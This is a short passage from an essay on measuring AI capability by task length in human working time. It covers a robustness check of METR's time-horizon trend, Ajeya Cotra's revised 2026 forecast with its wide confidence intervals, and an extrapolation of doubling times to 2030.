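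Measuring tasks in human working time may be the first thing to fail, because it requires somebody who can do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those METR had to estimate because nobody had completed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

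Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had the same problem. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The figure of 27 hours in November is close to the original forecast, but the comparison is only rough because METR had since added harder tasks.

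If task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2030, the last year in Vinge's range, they would reach about 180 years of full-time work, which is too long to measure by timing a person.
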